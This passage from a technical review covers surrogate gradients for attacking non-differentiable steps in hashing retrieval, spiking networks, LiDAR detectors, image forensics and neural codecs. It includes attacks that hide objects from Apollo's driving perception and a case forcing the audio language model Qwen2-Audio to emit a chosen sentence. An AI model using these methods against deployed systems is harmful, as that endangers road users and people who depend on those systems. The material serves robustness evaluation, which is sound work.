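These results don't transfer directly to a softmax that replaces a quantiser. Scaling the scores can't restore a gradient that a hard step has multiplied by zero, and Gupta and Ajanthan acknowledge that scaling has no effect in directions where the Jacobian is zero. They also found no gradient masking in binary networks trained on ImageNet, which keep their first and last layers in full precision, so ordinary PGD was enough to attack them.

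### Attacks on hashing for image search

A deep hashing system turns a picture into $K$ numbers, keeps only their signs, and finds stored pictures whose codes differ in few positions. The sign function is the hard step. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (2020) replaces it with a tanh and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{K}\, h^\top \tanh(\alpha f(x'))$$

where $f(x')$ is the network's output for the altered picture, $h$ the code that the attacker wants, and $\alpha$ a steepness between 0 and 1. The attack includes $\alpha$ specifically to prevent vanishing gradients. For an output of 5, the derivative of $\tanh(\alpha f)$ is about 0.0002 with $\alpha=1$ and 0.079 with $\alpha=0.1$, more than 400 times larger. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) uses the same relaxation both to pull a picture towards a chosen code and to push it away from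 the codes of related pictures.

*Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) drops the tanh and uses $f(x')$ itself, which is the least steep option. Its gradient never vanishes, but the attack can improve its score by pushing further on a bit that has already flipped. The method therefore concentrates on the bits whose signs haven't yet changed.

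A steep tanh also gives very little gradient to flipped bits once they are well past zero. With $\alpha=1$, a bit at −3 that the attacker wanted to be negative has about 1% of the gradient of a bit near zero. But a bit at +3 that still needs to flip has the same small gradient. Explicitly selecting the unflipped bits excludes the flipped ones without shrinking the gradients of bits that are far from flipping, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on steepness to exclude them.

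### Surrogate width in spiking networks

A spiking neuron adds its inputs to a running total called the membrane potential, $u$. It outputs 1 when $u$ reaches a threshold $V$, and 0 otherwise. Designers train networks of these neurons with a surrogate gradient, a smooth curve that replaces the derivative of this jump, and early evaluations used the same curve to attack them.

*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) warns that testing spiking networks with the surrogate gradient used in training can make them seem more robust than ordinary networks. A single-step attack using the training surrogate left an earlier defended network with 45.01% accuracy and the paper's own with 53.61%. Changing the surrogate's shape or width produced stronger attacks on the same networks.

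*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that an attacker may not know the training surrogate anyway, because a finished network doesn't need it to run. The paper describes the familiar trade-off: a sharp surrogate makes most gradients zero, and a flat one no longer follows the loss. It sets the width from the network itself:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-V-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

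where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the membrane potentials and $b$ a shift. Without the shift, this is the exact derivative of the jump after averaging it over Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$. For a neuron at distance $m$ from its threshold, the derivative is largest when $\sigma=m$, so the best width again grows with the distance. Using the spread of the potentials gives a reasonable width for typical neurons, though not for each one.

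Most neurons are silent most of the time, so most potentials lie below the threshold, and their gradients would dominate without the shift. The attack sets $b=0.5\sigma$, which gives a neuron one standard deviation above the threshold 2.7 times the weight of one the same distance below. The attack reached a 100% success rate on ImageNet without knowing the training surrogate.

*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) runs a separate ten-step PGD attack with each of several surrogates, stopping when one succeeds. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails, so the measured accuracy can't be higher than it would be under any one of those attacks. This procedure is useful when the best steepness differs between inputs. It would also work for a softmax over codewords. The attacker could try four or five temperatures, each several times higher than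 the last, using up to four or five times as much compute as a single attack.

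## Making counts, histograms and cell features differentiable

Rounding an image and looking up a codeword for a vector both preserve the shape of the data, so an attacker can at least try the identity as a surrogate for either. Handwritten feature extractors usually change that shape. The Apollo driving platform, for example, converts a list of laser points, each with three coordinates and a brightness, into a ground grid with eight numbers per cell, which is the input to its network. The identity cannot map a list to a grid, so the attacker needs a surrogate that specifies which cells each point affects and by how much.

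### Why cell features have no useful gradient

Two of Apollo's eight features, the cell's direction and distance from the sensor, are constants. The other six depend on the points in the cell: how many there are, whether there are any, their maximum and mean height, their mean brightness, and the brightness of the highest point.

Suppose a cell holds three points at heights 0.5, 1.0 and 1.8. The count is 3, the maximum height is 1.8 and the mean height is 1.1. Sliding the tallest point sideways within the cell changes none of these numbers, so their derivatives with respect to its horizontal position are zero. When the point crosses the border, the count drops abruptly to 2, the maximum to 1.0 and the mean to 0.75. The cell remains marked as occupied until the last point leaves.

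Cao and colleagues attribute the zero gradients to this hard assignment of points to cells. Vertical movement is a partial exception, because the maximum and mean have ordinary derivatives with respect to height. Raising the tallest point by 0.1 raises the maximum by 0.1 and the mean by 0.033. But an attacker who uses only these derivatives cannot tell whether moving a point into the next cell would help.

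### Soft counts with trilinear weights

In their 2019 attack, Cao and colleagues let each point contribute to several cells. They divide the space above the ground grid into layers, which gives a three-dimensional grid, and share each point among the eight cells whose centres surround it. With distances measured in cells, the soft count of cell $c$ is

$$G_c = \sum_i (1-|u_c-u_i|)\,(1-|v_c-v_i|)\,(1-|w_c-w_i|)$$

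where the sum covers points less than one cell from the centre along every axis. Along a single axis, a point 0.3 from one centre gives that cell 0.7 and the next cell 0.3. The eight weights always add up to one, so the total count stays correct.

If $g_a$ and $g_{a+1}$ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the counts of two neighbouring cells, a point between their centres has gradient $g_{a+1}-g_a$ along the axis joining them. The attack therefore moves the point towards the cell where an extra point would raise the loss more. *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2020), which trains a detector through a similar soft count, describes these gradients as forces that push points out of some cells and pull them into others.

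A surrogate that takes less computation omits the comparison between cells. *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (2025) keeps the hard assignment on the forward pass and gives each point a scaled copy of the gradient at its nearest cell. This is enough to train the network that chooses where to scan, but the gradient contains no information about neighboring cells.

Cao and colleagues build the other features from the soft count. If $T_p$ is the height of layer $p$, the mean and maximum height in a column are

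$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum_p G_p T_p}{\sum_p G_p + 10^{-7}}, \qquad \text{max} = \max_p\ \mathrm{sign}(G_p)\,T_p$$

The small constant prevents division by zero in an empty column. The derivative of the mean with respect to $G_p$ is $(T_p-\text{mean})/\sum_p G_p$, so adding weight to a layer whose $T_p$ is above the mean raises the mean. The sign function, which also serves as the occupancy feature, is 1 for any positive count and 0 for an empty cell. Because it is itself a hard step, Cao and colleagues use the straight-through estimator for it.

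In a column with two points at height 1.0 and one at 2.3, all horizontally centred, the soft counts in layers 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 0.7 and 0.3. The mean height is 1.43, which equals the true mean. The maximum is 3, because the 0.3 in the third layer is positive and the sign function turns it into 1. The backward pass replaces the sign function with the identity, so the derivative of this maximum with respect to the top point's height is 3, when the true derivative is 1. The gradient's direction is right, but its size grows with the layer's height.

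The sign function causes a similar error in the occupancy feature. As the formula is written, one off-centre point gives positive weight to four ground cells, so the function marks all four as occupied.

### Steeper weights and a mixture

Trilinear weights have good gradients but produce inaccurate counts. If points lie evenly across the cells, a point's own cell receives on average 0.75 of its weight along each axis, or $0.75^3=0.42$ in three dimensions. On average, more than half of a point's count therefore goes to the wrong cells.

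To reduce this error, Cao and colleagues replaced the distance $\delta$ along each axis with

$$d(\delta) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(\mu(\delta-1)), \qquad \mu=20$$

and used $1-d$ as the weight. At an offset of 0.3, the trilinear weight is 0.7 with a slope of size 1, while this weight is almost exactly 1 with a slope of about $3\times10^{-11}$.

The threshold of 1 is probably a misprint if $\delta$ is the distance from a cell's centre, as in the trilinear formula. With a threshold of 1, a neighbouring cell whose centre is 0.7 away would also receive almost full weight, and a single point could count almost fully in eight cells. The same group's later work puts the threshold at the cell's border, half a cell from the centre. With that correction, the slope at an offset of 0.3 is 0.013, which is small but usable.

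Their third version mixes a steeper tanh with a linear distance:

$$d(\delta) = \alpha\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(5\mu(\delta-\tfrac12))\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\delta$$

The threshold is again moved to one half. The parameter $\alpha$ balances accuracy against the availability of gradients. The linear part guarantees a slope of at least $1-\alpha$ everywhere, however steep the tanh is. The table compares the versions, and its last column again assumes evenly spread points.

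| Weight | Value at offset 0.3 | Size of slope at 0.3 | Share of count in wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trilinear | 0.70 | 1 | 58% |
| tanh, slope 20 | 0.9997 | 0.013 | 10% |
| tanh, slope 100 | about 1 | about $10^{-15}$ | 2% |
| Mixture with α = 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.1 | 9% |

The mixture is about as accurate as the tanh with slope 20, but its gradient at this offset is more than seven times larger. The difference is even larger near the centre of a cell, where the tanh is almost flat. The mixture looks like the better choice for an attacker who wants to use the same function in both passes.

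### Transfer to the real preprocessing

An object that escapes detection with soft counts must also escape when Apollo counts the points normally. Cao and colleagues found that the trilinear version's errors changed the network's output and made this transfer difficult, and that the tanh version transferred better. Their heat maps of the counts and the network's output make the improvement credible, but its size is unknown because they give no success rate for each version.

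They do report transfer results for the finished attack. One object went undetected at all five angles they list, from −10° to 10°, in both the approximate model and Apollo itself. Another went undetected at all nine positions tested. Because the attack had optimised the objects for these same settings, the tests measure how closely the approximate model matches Apollo more than how well the objects generalise.

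The gradient attack did modestly better than an evolutionary search, which uses no derivatives. For a smaller object, the gradient attack succeeded in 32 of 45 placements and the evolutionary search in 28. For a larger object, the figures were 23 and 16.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, extended the method to systems that combine both sensors. They start with a single quantity, soft point-inclusion, which approximates whether a given point lies in a given cell. For a cell of length $L$, the distance along the first axis is

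$$d = \frac L2 + \frac L2\tanh\left(\mu\left(|u_c-u_i|-\frac L2\right)\right)$$

The inclusion value $I_{ic}$ is the product of $1-d/L$ and the matching factors for the other two axes. In the paper's example, cells have side 1 and the point (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) lies in the cell centred at (1, 1, 0). The trilinear value is $0.8\times0.7\times0.9=0.504$, and the tanh value is 1.0 to the printed precision. On real scans, the paper's heat maps show clear errors in the trilinear counts and almost none in the tanh counts, but the paper again gives no overall error figure.

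The other features follow from $I_{ic}$:

- The count is $\sum_i I_{ic}$, and the density is the count divided by the cell's size.
- Occupancy is the sign of the count, with the identity on the backward pass.
- The mean height is $\sum_i I_{ic}w_i$ divided by the count.
- The maximum and minimum heights are the largest and smallest values of $I_{ic}w_i$.

The last formula can give the wrong minimum or maximum height, because a point outside the cell has $I_{ic}=0$ and contributes a height of zero. The minimum is therefore always zero if all the heights are positive, and the maximum is always zero if they are all negative, as they can be when measured from a sensor on a car's roof. An implementation should take the minimum and maximum only over points with substantial inclusion values.

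Cao and colleagues also varied the slope $\mu$ in 20 driving scenes. The middle columns of the table below assume cells one unit wide and 32-bit arithmetic, in which the gradient of a steep tanh is zero far from the border.

| Slope | Share of count in wrong cells | Share of cell width with a nonzero gradient | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 100% | 75% |
| 100 | 2% | 18% | 100% |
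| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 60% |

The attack got worse in both directions, as expected from the general trade-off. Gradients from only 18% of the cell width were enough because the attack moves the corners of a surface, and each corner affects many laser points, some of which are likely to be near a cell border. Like a softmax temperature, the slope needs rescaling when the cell size changes.

In the same study, the gradient attack succeeded in all 100 scenes and a genetic algorithm in 9, even though the genetic algorithm tried twice as many candidates. Cao and colleagues credit the differentiable cell features. But to succeed, an attack also had to make the camera network miss the object, and the genetic algorithm had no gradient from that network either. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of gradients in general, and the much smaller gap in 2019 may be closer to what the differentiable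 cell features contribute.

### Occupied and empty voxels

The most informative comparison of surrogates concerns occupancy alone. Networks for large 3D scenes often divide space into small cubes called voxels and run their calculations only at voxels that contain a point. Tao, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network*, write each such calculation as $o\,\Phi$, where $o$ is 1 for an occupied voxel and 0 for an empty one. The product rule gives

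$$\frac{\partial (o\,\Phi)}{\partial x} = o\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x} + \Phi\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial x}$$

An ordinary attack uses only the first term, which is zero for empty voxels. Its input gradient omits the effect of filling or emptying a voxel, but can still be nonzero, so the omission is easy to miss.

Tao and colleagues approximate occupancy in two steps. The first gives each point a membership value, with distances $d_{n,k}$ from the voxel's centre measured in voxels. The second is a smooth version of "at least one point is inside":

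$$r_n = \prod_{k=1}^{3}\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(d_{n,k}-0.5)}}, \qquad \hat o = 1-\prod_n(1-r_n)$$

The membership value is the same function as the corrected tanh weight, with $\mu=\lambda/2$. The second step replaces the identity gradient used for the sign function, and its gradients differ from the identity's when a voxel contains several points. The derivative of $\hat o$ with respect to $r_n$ is the product of $1-r_m$ over all the other points. A lone point gets a derivative of 1, while each of three points with membership 0.9 gets 0.01, because removing one of them would leave the voxel occupied. The identity would give every point a derivative of 1, which overstates the effect of moving one point but may help when the attacker needs to move several points out together.

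They attacked a network that labels every point in scans of indoor rooms, with voxels 2 cm wide. The scores are the mean overlap between predicted and true labels, so lower scores mean a stronger attack. The score before the attack was 72.22%. Besides their sigmoid, they tried linear weights like Cao and colleagues' trilinear ones, and a radial basis function, $e^{-\lVert d\rVert^2}$, divided by 26 for points outside the voxel.

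| Budget | Random movement | Gradient without the occupancy term | Linear weights | Radial basis function | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 71.22% | 60.44% | 68.08% | 36.14% | 25.79% |
| 1 cm | 70.07% | 55.51% | 60.21% | 16.62% | 11.51% |
| 2 cm | 57.30% | 38.65% | 32.62% | 8.29% | 5.76% |
| 5 cm | 15.58% | 8.70% | 11.73% | 5.00% | 3.83% |

At three of the four budgets, linear weights were worse than leaving occupancy out. A poor surrogate can therefore weaken an attack that already has a partial gradient. The radial basis function also has a gentle slope, but dividing by 26 makes its value drop sharply at the voxel's border, much as real occupancy does. Its good results suggest that accurate values on the forward pass mattered more than a large gradient at the border. Tao and colleagues tuned the sigmoid's $\lambda$ for each budget, which gave it a further advantage.

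Tao, Duan and colleagues (2022) drew three criteria from this experience in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks*. A surrogate should match the hard function in most places, change noticeably near its border, and have a smooth gradient that neither vanishes nor explodes. They also state that the soft occupancy worked better on the forward pass than the real one, but they publish no figures for this comparison. Athalye and colleagues found the opposite for thermometer encoding, so an evaluator should try both.

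The occupancy term matters little on outdoor driving scans, where the network also receives each point's coordinates as features. Adding the term lowered the score by less than one percentage point at every budget, so the ordinary gradient was already good enough there.

### Counting pairs of pixels

Image forensics provides the best-documented example outside laser scanning. Some detectors of computer-generated photographs never look at the picture directly. For each colour channel, they count how often a pixel of value $i$ has a right-hand neighbour of value $j$, and a network classifies the resulting 256 by 256 table, called a co-occurrence matrix:

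$$C_{i,j} = \sum_{k,l}\delta(X_{k,l}-i)\,\delta(X_{k,l+1}-j)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 at zero and 0 at every other whole number. Goebel and Manjunath (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Co-Occurrence Features for GAN Detection*, replaced $\delta$ with a function $f$ that agrees with it at whole numbers and varies smoothly in between. Each pair then contributes to at most four entries, and its contributions add up to one. Goebel and Manjunath tried the triangle $1-|x|$, which is the trilinear weight along one axis, and the raised cosine $(1+\cos\pi x)/2$, and reported better results with the cosine.

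The surrogate is exact for any stored image because its pixel values are whole numbers. But the cosine's derivative, $-\frac{\pi}{2}\sin\pi x$, is zero at every whole number, so the gradient at an unmodified image is zero and the attack has to start from slightly perturbed pixels.

Goebel and Manjunath ran 40 steps of PGD with a budget of one grey level out of 255, then rounded the pixels, which restores the real counts. The detector's accuracy on generated images fell from 98.4% to 0%. The same images reduced the accuracy of a second detector with a different network from 98.1% to 8.3%. These results are stronger evidence of fidelity than the heat maps for LiDAR, because the final images go through the exact extractor.

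A second attack does not use the classifier and instead tries to give a generated image the co-occurrence matrix of a real photograph. It revealed another weakness of local weights. Suppose the values 1, 2 and 3 must become 2, 3 and 4. The gap at 4 attracts only values within one unit of it, so it does not move the 1. Goebel and Manjunath therefore compared the matrices at nine scales, dividing the pixel values by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, so that distant values share an entry at the coarser scales. In 100 small random tests with added noise, the multi-scale loss always reached the target, while the single-scale loss did so 8 times. The same method could help in a LiDAR attack if a point must move several cells.

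With no penalty on the size of the pixel changes, the multi-scale attack reduced the two detectors to 3.0% and 3.9%. The first detector kept 33.2% under the strongest penalty tested.

Attacks transferred less consistently in an earlier study, *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors* (2018). Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues used a network that reproduces co-occurrence features of filtered images, with a softmax replacing hard bin assignment. They attacked this network with a single gradient step of one grey level, then tested the resulting images on a conventional detector that uses the hard features. The table gives the share of manipulated images that each detector caught.

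| Manipulation | Hard detector, no attack | Soft network, attacked | Hard detector, same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| Enlargement by 1.5 | 100.00% | 18.91% | 18.76% |
| Slight blur | 99.12% | 15.67% | 1.05% |
| 3 by 3 median filter | 99.80% | 6.43% | 92.29% |

Three of the four attacks transferred well, but the fourth hardly transferred at all. The softmax may not be the cause, because the soft network also had a different classifier and further training. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who tested only median-filtered images on the hard detector could have mistaken a failed transfer for robustness.

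### Histograms, texture codes and visual words

Other extractors have many differentiable versions, but there is little evidence from attacks that use them. *Quantification using Permutation-Invariant Networks based on Histograms* (2024) describes soft histograms whose bins use linear weights, radial basis functions or pairs of sigmoids, all designed for training. *Differentiable Histogram with Hard-Binning* (2020) approximates ordinary bins closely, with an absolute error of 0.000158 against the NumPy library. That figure measures only the forward pass, not how useful the gradient is.

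*Histogram Layers for Neural Engineered Features* (2024) makes local binary patterns trainable. These patterns describe texture by comparing each pixel with its neighbours, turning the results into a code and counting how often each code occurs. An attacker therefore has to replace both the comparisons and the counts with differentiable approximations. The paper measures classification accuracy and does not test attacks.

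A bag of visual words counts how many of an image's local features $z_i$ are nearest to each codeword. Soft assignment turns the count for codeword $j$ into $b_j=\sum_i w_j(z_i)$. If $g_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $b_j$, the earlier formula for the gradient of a softmax weight gives

$$\nabla_{z_i} L = \frac2T\sum_j w_j(z_i)\,g_j\,(e_j-s(z_i))$$

Adding the same constant to every $g_j$ changes nothing, because the weighted differences $e_j-s$ sum to zero. Only differences in $g_j$ between bins move a feature, as with laser points and cells. How well such an attack transfers to hard counts remains to be measured.

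## Choosing a substitute for learned tokenisers and codecs

A learned tokeniser or audio codec consists mostly of neural networks, which have exact derivatives. Only the codebook lookup between them is non-differentiable. An attacker can replace just the lookup, or treat the whole tokeniser as one non-differentiable step, as Athalye and colleagues did with JPEG. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this decision matters at least as much as whether the substitute is the identity or a softmax.

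### Encoder, codebooks and decoder

A tokeniser turns a signal into a sequence of codeword numbers, called tokens, so that a language model can process sound or images much as it processes text. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. An encoder network $E$ converts the signal into a shorter sequence of vectors, often called embeddings. A quantiser replaces each vector with its nearest codeword, and a decoder network $G$ can turn the codewords back into a signal. Neural audio codecs use this design for compression.

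A single codebook is usually too coarse for good sound, so many codecs use residual vector quantisation. The first codebook quantises the encoder's vector, and each later codebook quantises the error that the previous one left over:

$$r_1 = E(x), \qquad q_k = Q_k(r_k), \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k, \qquad z_q = \sum_{k=1}^N q_k$$

Here $Q_k$ is the lookup in codebook $k$, and the decoder receives the sum $z_q$. The codec EnCodec produces 75 vectors per second and has 1,024 codewords in each codebook, so each token takes ten bits. Six codebooks therefore use 4,500 bits per second, compared with 384,000 for uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate.

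Suppose that each vector is a single number and that the three codebooks are {0, 1}, {−0.25, 0.25} and {−0.125, 0.125}.

| Input | First codeword | Second codeword | Third codeword | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.51 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.70 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.625 |

Raising the input from 0.49 to 0.51 changes all three tokens, but the output moves by only 0.25, the smallest step this quantiser can make. Changing only the first token would move the output by 1. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor guide to how far the output has moved.

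Guo and colleagues report that designers usually get the gradient they need to train the encoder by applying the straight-through estimator at the lookup. An attacker who has the codec's training code therefore already has a working surrogate. With this estimator at every codebook, the first residual $r_2=r_1-q_1$ has a derivative of zero, so the later codebooks add nothing to the derivative of the whole stack, which is the identity for any $N$.

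### Codecs in front of speech recognisers

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested the codecs EnCodec, DAC and Mimi as defences for the speech recognisers Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They used the codecs as released and varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A stronger attack gives a higher rate, which can exceed 100% when the recogniser adds many words.

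They compared three attacks on sound samples between −1 and 1. Each attack took 100 sign steps of ε/40 from a random start. The simplest was PGD on the recogniser alone, with the codec added only for the final test. The second was BPDA with EOT, which ran the real codec in the forward pass and replaced the whole codec with the identity in the backward pass. It averaged over eight copies of the input with slight Gaussian noise. The codecs are deterministic, so the purpose of the averaging was to smooth over the borders between codewords.

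The third attack, SoftVQ-PGD, replaced every lookup with the soft assignment described earlier and lowered the temperature from about 1.0 to 0.1 during the run. It used the exact derivatives of the encoder and decoder, without EOT. Prescott and colleagues restored the real lookup before measuring the attack's success.

The table gives Whisper's word error rates. Without a codec, the rate was 5.25% on clean speech and 38.46% under PGD at a budget of 0.001. MP3 and Opus are conventional codecs.

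| Codec | PGD on the recogniser alone, 0.001 | BPDA with EOT, 0.005 | BPDA with EOT, 0.01 | BPDA with EOT, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.59% | 59.15% | 104.69% | 107.46% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 21.87% | 32.57% | 55.08% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53% | 7.10% | 11.15% | 24.66% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07% | 7.03% | 8.70% | 16.09% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94% | 7.04% | 10.77% | 23.15% |

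At a budget of 0.005, BPDA left Whisper with an error rate of about 7% behind all three neural codecs. PGD on the recogniser alone had already reached 10.53% behind EnCodec with a budget of only 0.001. Every perturbation within 0.001 is also within 0.005, so the true worst-case error rate behind EnCodec at 0.005 must be at least 10.53%. BPDA should have done at least as well as PGD, since it could have used the same perturbations and also had the real codec in its forward pass. Its 7% therefore reflects a failed attack and isn't evidence of a good defence. With DAC in place, BPDA still did worse than PGD, even with ten times the budget.

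Sampling is unlikely to explain the reversal. Prescott and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 recordings and the other two attacks on 500 of the same recordings. For PGD to have scored only 7.10% on those 500, it would have had to average about 14% on the rest. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for any of the three codecs. The reversal is not clear with wav2vec 2.0. Behind EnCodec, for example, the error rate rose from 5.67% to 6.93%, a small gain for five times the budget.

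The same BPDA attack was very effective against MP3, so the implementation was not simply broken. More computation did not seem to help either. In trials on 50 recordings, changing the number of noisy copies, the noise level or the number of steps did not alter the overall pattern.

Prescott and colleagues give the soft attack's error rates only in graphs, so they can't be compared exactly with the 7%. They report that at a budget of 0.005 it generally caused the most errors of the three attacks, and that its loss rose much further than BPDA's during the run. The apparent effect of the number of codebooks also depended on the attack. Under PGD on the recogniser alone, an intermediate number often looked best, because using few codebooks damaged the speech and using many preserved the perturbation. Under the soft attack, the error rate mostly stayed level or fell as codebooks were added, although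 DAC with Whisper was an exception. An engineer who chose the number of codebooks from the PGD results would therefore get a setting that was good only against an uninformed attacker.

### What the soft attack changed

Prescott and colleagues attribute BPDA's weakness to the identity substitute, which carries no information about how the codec selects codewords. However, the two attacks differ in more than how they handle the lookup.

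| Attack | Lookup on the forward pass | Derivative of encoder and decoder | Derivative of the lookup | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Real | Replaced by the identity | Replaced by the identity | Yes |
| SoftVQ-PGD | Softmax | Exact | Softmax | No |
| Untested alternative | Real | Exact | Identity | Optional |

BPDA moves the input along $v$, the gradient of the recogniser's loss at the codec's output. The untested alternative would move it along $J_E^\top J_G^\top v$, where $J_E$ and $J_G$ are the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder. Comparing that attack with SoftVQ-PGD would come much closer to isolating the effect of the softmax, and comparing it with BPDA would show how much the two networks' derivatives help.

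The networks' derivatives are likely to matter for two reasons. First, the encoder barely responds to some changes in the waveform. $J_E^\top$ largely removes those directions from the gradient, whereas with the identity the attack uses part of its perturbation budget on them. Second, the decoder builds a new waveform and is usually trained partly to sound realistic, so its output may not line up with the input sample by sample. At 16,000 samples per second, a 2 kHz tone repeats every eight samples, so if the codec shifts that tone by four samples, the identity gives the gradient the wrong sign.

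The softmax itself may matter less as codebooks are added. Write $J_k$ for the Jacobian of the soft version of codebook $k$. Each residual's derivative is the previous one's multiplied by $I-J_k$, so the derivative of the whole stack is

$$\frac{\partial z_q}{\partial r_1} = I - (I-J_N)\cdots(I-J_2)(I-J_1)$$

If every $J_k$ were the scalar 0.3, this would be 0.51 for two codebooks, 0.88 for six and 0.99 for twelve. With many codebooks, a moderately gentle softmax is therefore almost the same as a straight-through step. Prescott and colleagues found the soft attack's largest gains at small and intermediate numbers of codebooks, which fits their explanation. It fits the explanation based on the encoder and decoder equally well, because a codec with few codebooks changes the waveform more, which makes the identity a worse surrogate for the whole codec.

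### Straight-through at the codebook alone

Image tokenisers provide evidence about the untested alternative. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that read quantised features. They used a straight-through step at the lookup and exact gradients everywhere else. One classifier used UniTok, a tokeniser with eight codebooks that work in parallel instead of on residuals. The attack reduced this classifier's accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished kinds of photograph, from 99.2% to 0.0% at a budget of 2/255.

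That result comes from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients, so the straight-through step may not explain the attack's success on every image. But the gradient-based attacks in the collection alone reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on another tokeniser, TiTok, from 75.8% to 0.0% at the same budget.

These systems have no decoder between the lookup and the classifier. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) come closer to the codec experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. They passed chest X-rays, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions through a tokeniser, decoded the tokens into images and gave those to a diagnostic classifier. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random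 negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every positive case scores below every negative one.

Their supervised attack ran for 50 steps, backpropagating the classifier's loss through the decoder, quantiser and encoder. At a budget of 2/255, it reduced the average AUC for all four tokenisers from 0.85–0.95 to at most 0.005. Because the pixels run from −1 to 1, that budget equals only 1/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

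Loughzali and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder, the decoder or both as a defence, and attacked the results using a straight-through estimator at the quantiser. AUCs fell from between 0.858 and 0.996 against old adversarial examples to about zero for the three tokenisers with learned codebooks, but FSQ, which rounds each number to fixed levels, kept AUCs between 0.014 and 0.781 on two of the datasets. FSQ's remaining AUCs could reflect real robustness or a failed attack, and they did not try another surrogate, which might have shown which it was.

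For learned image codebooks, the identity works well enough as a substitute for the lookup in the backward pass when the surrounding networks keep their own derivatives. Prescott and colleagues' BPDA therefore probably failed mainly because it also replaced the encoder and decoder with the identity. The evidence from images doesn't prove this, because speech recognisers and residual codebooks may behave differently.

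The identity can still stand in for a whole codec when the attacker has no derivative for it. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, used it for Opus, whose compiled code cannot pass gradients back. They tried to make Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, output a chosen sentence. One version of the attack changed the waveform directly, and the other changed EnCodec's vectors before quantisation and decoded them into a waveform. Both versions then ran the waveform through the real Opus at a randomly chosen bitrate and used the identity on the backward pass.

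On 50 recordings at 64 to 192 kilobits per second, the waveform attack succeeded 22% to 26% of the time, and the attack through EnCodec 80% to 88%. Since both used the same surrogate for Opus, the difference came from the form of the perturbation. EnCodec's decoder puts most of the perturbation at frequencies that Opus preserves, with 88.4% of its energy below 4 kHz, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. An attacker can therefore compensate for a crude gradient by restricting the search to changes that the codec preserves.

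This method has two drawbacks for measuring robustness. Roh and colleagues limited how much EnCodec's vectors could change, rather than how much each audio sample could change, and the resulting perturbations were loud, with about a quarter of the recording's power. Measuring robust accuracy under a fixed limit per audio sample would require an extra projection after decoding. The gradient through Opus was also noisy, so the attack had to run about 30% of its steps without Opus before it could make steady progress with it.

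### Blended codewords on the forward pass

SoftVQ-PGD also relaxes the forward pass, which Athalye and colleagues had found made attacks on PixelDefend and thermometer encoding less effective. Relaxation may do less harm with a codec, because the decoder receives sums of codewords, whereas a classifier trained on thermometer codes has only received zeros and ones. Six codebooks of 1,024 entries allow about $10^{18}$ different sums, so a blend may lie close to one that the real codec can produce. In Roh and colleagues' attack, EnCodec's decoder produced intelligible speech from vectors that had never passed through a codebook, which supports the idea that a decoder can handle relaxed inputs.

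The number of possible sums can't be the whole explanation. Two codebooks allow only about a million sums, spread through 128 dimensions in EnCodec's case, yet the soft attack did particularly well with few codebooks. Perhaps the exact derivatives of the encoder and decoder helped more than the blending hurt. The falling temperature should also have reduced the mismatch towards the end of the run.

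A different temperature schedule could make the attack stronger. Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for every codec and number of codebooks, and they acknowledge that its effective steepness varies with the scale of the vectors. It must also vary within a single codec, because residuals shrink from one codebook to the next. If each codebook halves the typical residual, squared distances fall by a factor of four each time, and the sixth softmax is about 1,000 times gentler than the first relative to its own codebook. A softmax this gentle outputs nearly the average of all its codewords, so the later codebooks contribute little detail. Scaling the temperature separately for each codebook would correct this.

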